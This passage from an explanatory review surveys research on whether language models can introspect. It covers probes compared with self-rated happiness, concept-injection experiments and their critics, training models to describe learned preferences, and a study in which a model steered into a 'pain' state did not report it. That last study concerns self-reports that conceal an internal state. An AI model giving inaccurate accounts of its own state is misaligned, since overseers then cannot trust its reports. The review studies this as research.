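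The ratings were only weakly related to the probes' readings from before the question. Over ten turns, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probes' readings fell. The relationship was clearly stronger for readings taken as the model began its answer. A difference of one standard deviation in those readings went with a difference of 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations in the rating, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 for readings from before the question.

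The question about feelings itself changed the state, moving the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as much, so the change doesn't seem to be an emotional reaction to being asked about feelings. Any request for a number may put the network into a rather different state from ordinary conversation.

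When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the average rating moved by 0.9 to 2.1 points the expected way, so the models do use this information in their ratings. But the ratings don't reliably distinguish the states. The rating for a state was most closely connected with the probe for that same state in only 9 of 32 cases. In one Llama model, the happiness rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the happiness probe.

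Someone who asks for a rating of a state "right now" usually wants to know about the state before the question, although the rating could reasonably be read as an accurate report of the state at the moment of answering. Nobody can go back and examine a person's earlier state, but researchers can record an open model's activations before they ask, and then they have less need for the rating.

### The sceptical case

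Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the injection experiments may show only that models notice anomalies of any kind. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without directly changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B, which was good at detecting real injections, also called many of these trials injections.

That result alone is weak, because the model could only choose between an injection and no intervention, and neither described the trial correctly. But when the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama's choices were close to chance. Two other models also failed to distinguish injection from text manipulation.

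They also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels computed from its own activations. In one, the labels reflected whether the activations suggested that a described action was wrong. A model can predict such labels by judging the action, without access to its activations. When the researchers instead used labels unrelated to the text's meaning, accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the more common label.

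Their more general argument is about what introspection would have to be:

1. Everything a language model does, it does by computing with its activations.
2. A model that judges whether a film review is positive therefore uses its activations, but nobody calls this introspection.
3. So a report that depends on activations, even ones that no outsider can see, is not yet introspection in the strong sense.
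4. Strong introspection needs a second-order process, one that takes the model's representation of something as its object and can fail separately from it.

A person can give the right answer and be wrongly unsure of it, which is a failure of the second-order process alone. Singh and colleagues think that behavioural experiments cannot show that such a process exists without evidence about the mechanism.

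Philosophers disagree about whether people meet this standard. Some hold that introspection is an inner sense that monitors the mind, others that people learn about their own minds by interpretation, much as they learn about other people's. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately chose a definition that suits the second view. Singh and colleagues regard interpretive self-knowledge as easy to achieve and direct their criticism at claims that models have an inner sense.

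Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an anomaly can also be introspection. It meets Lindsey's criteria if the anomaly is inside the model, the report depends on it without going through the text, and the report does more than translate it into words. This seems right for the claim that a model has noticed something about its own state. A person who feels dizzy has noticed something internal, even if they can't tell whether illness or a spinning chair caused it. But if they say that someone has drugged them, they are making a claim about the cause, and being unable to tell causes apart counts heavily against that claim. Llama's failure counts against a claim about cause in the same way.

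The mechanism studies provide some of the evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for, since they show separate components for detecting an injection and for naming it. The studies don't settle whether those components represent the model's own state or just respond to unusual activations. Singh and colleagues interpret the results in the second way.

### When nobody has injected anything

Users who ask a model about itself don't inject vectors into it, so the experiments closest to ordinary use test states the model already has. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 open models questions such as which of two words better continues a sentence, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those words. If a model had privileged access, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit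 the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one that differs only in its random starting weights. They found no such advantage. A model's answer to a question like this may well be correct, and it is evidence about models of its type, but a user could learn as much by asking a near-identical model.

Other results are more favourable, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed. In a 2025 study, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. The models predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts did. Song, Mahowald and Hu object that differences between the models, rather than introspection, could explain the advantage.

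In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who wanted a washing machine. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data contained only the choices, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

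After 1,000 steps of training, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights. But the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences accurately without any training on descriptions. It could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because they were random.

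Training could still have produced the choices and the descriptions separately, so the researchers looked for a shared cause. They trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, with one model in each pair giving accurate descriptions and the other giving inaccurate ones. Then they estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and how much to describing. The average similarity between these two patterns of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the patterns are the same. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38, while in the others the choices relied most on layer 49. This is the best evidence so far of a grounded self-report without an injection, but it covers only a narrow kind of preference, and smaller models in the same family did not produce such reports.

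An ordinary statement such as "I care more about accuracy than speed" is therefore a reasonable prediction of what a large model will choose, and a user can test it by offering the model choices. It is weaker evidence of introspection, because even before this training, all but the smallest models described their choices more accurately than chance, and Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions.

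A statement about method, such as "I carried the 1", has less support. The addition case shows that a fluent, sensible explanation can describe a computation that never happened, but not how often this occurs. A user can check whether 95 is correct by following the explanation, since carrying the 1 is a valid method, but can't learn from it how the model got the answer.

If a model says that it notices something strange in its own processing, the injection experiments make it possible that the statement depends on a real internal change. How probable this is depends on how often such changes happen. Suppose the rates from *Latent Introspection* applied, with 39.9% correct detections and 0.8% false alarms. When half of all trials contain an injection, a "yes" is correct 98% of the time. If the change happened in one conversation in 1,000, it would be correct about 5% of the time:

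(0.001 × 0.399) ÷ (0.001 × 0.399 + 0.999 × 0.008) = 0.048

The rates for ordinary conversations are unknown and probably worse, because the experiments told the models what to look for. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injected concept. It said "yes" in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one.

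When a model rates its happiness as "7 out of 10", the rating carries some information about the network's condition after the question, mixed with information about other states. It is poor evidence of how the conversation had affected the model before the question.

Denials are even weaker evidence. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model whose activations researchers shifted into a "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it where the model formed its answer. But when asked about the state, the model reported pain almost no more often than in matched controls, with one exception of 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error, so the information had been available all along. Training a model to report its states would not necessarily solve the problem, because trained reports may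 rely on signals that only correlate with the state, as *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) notes.
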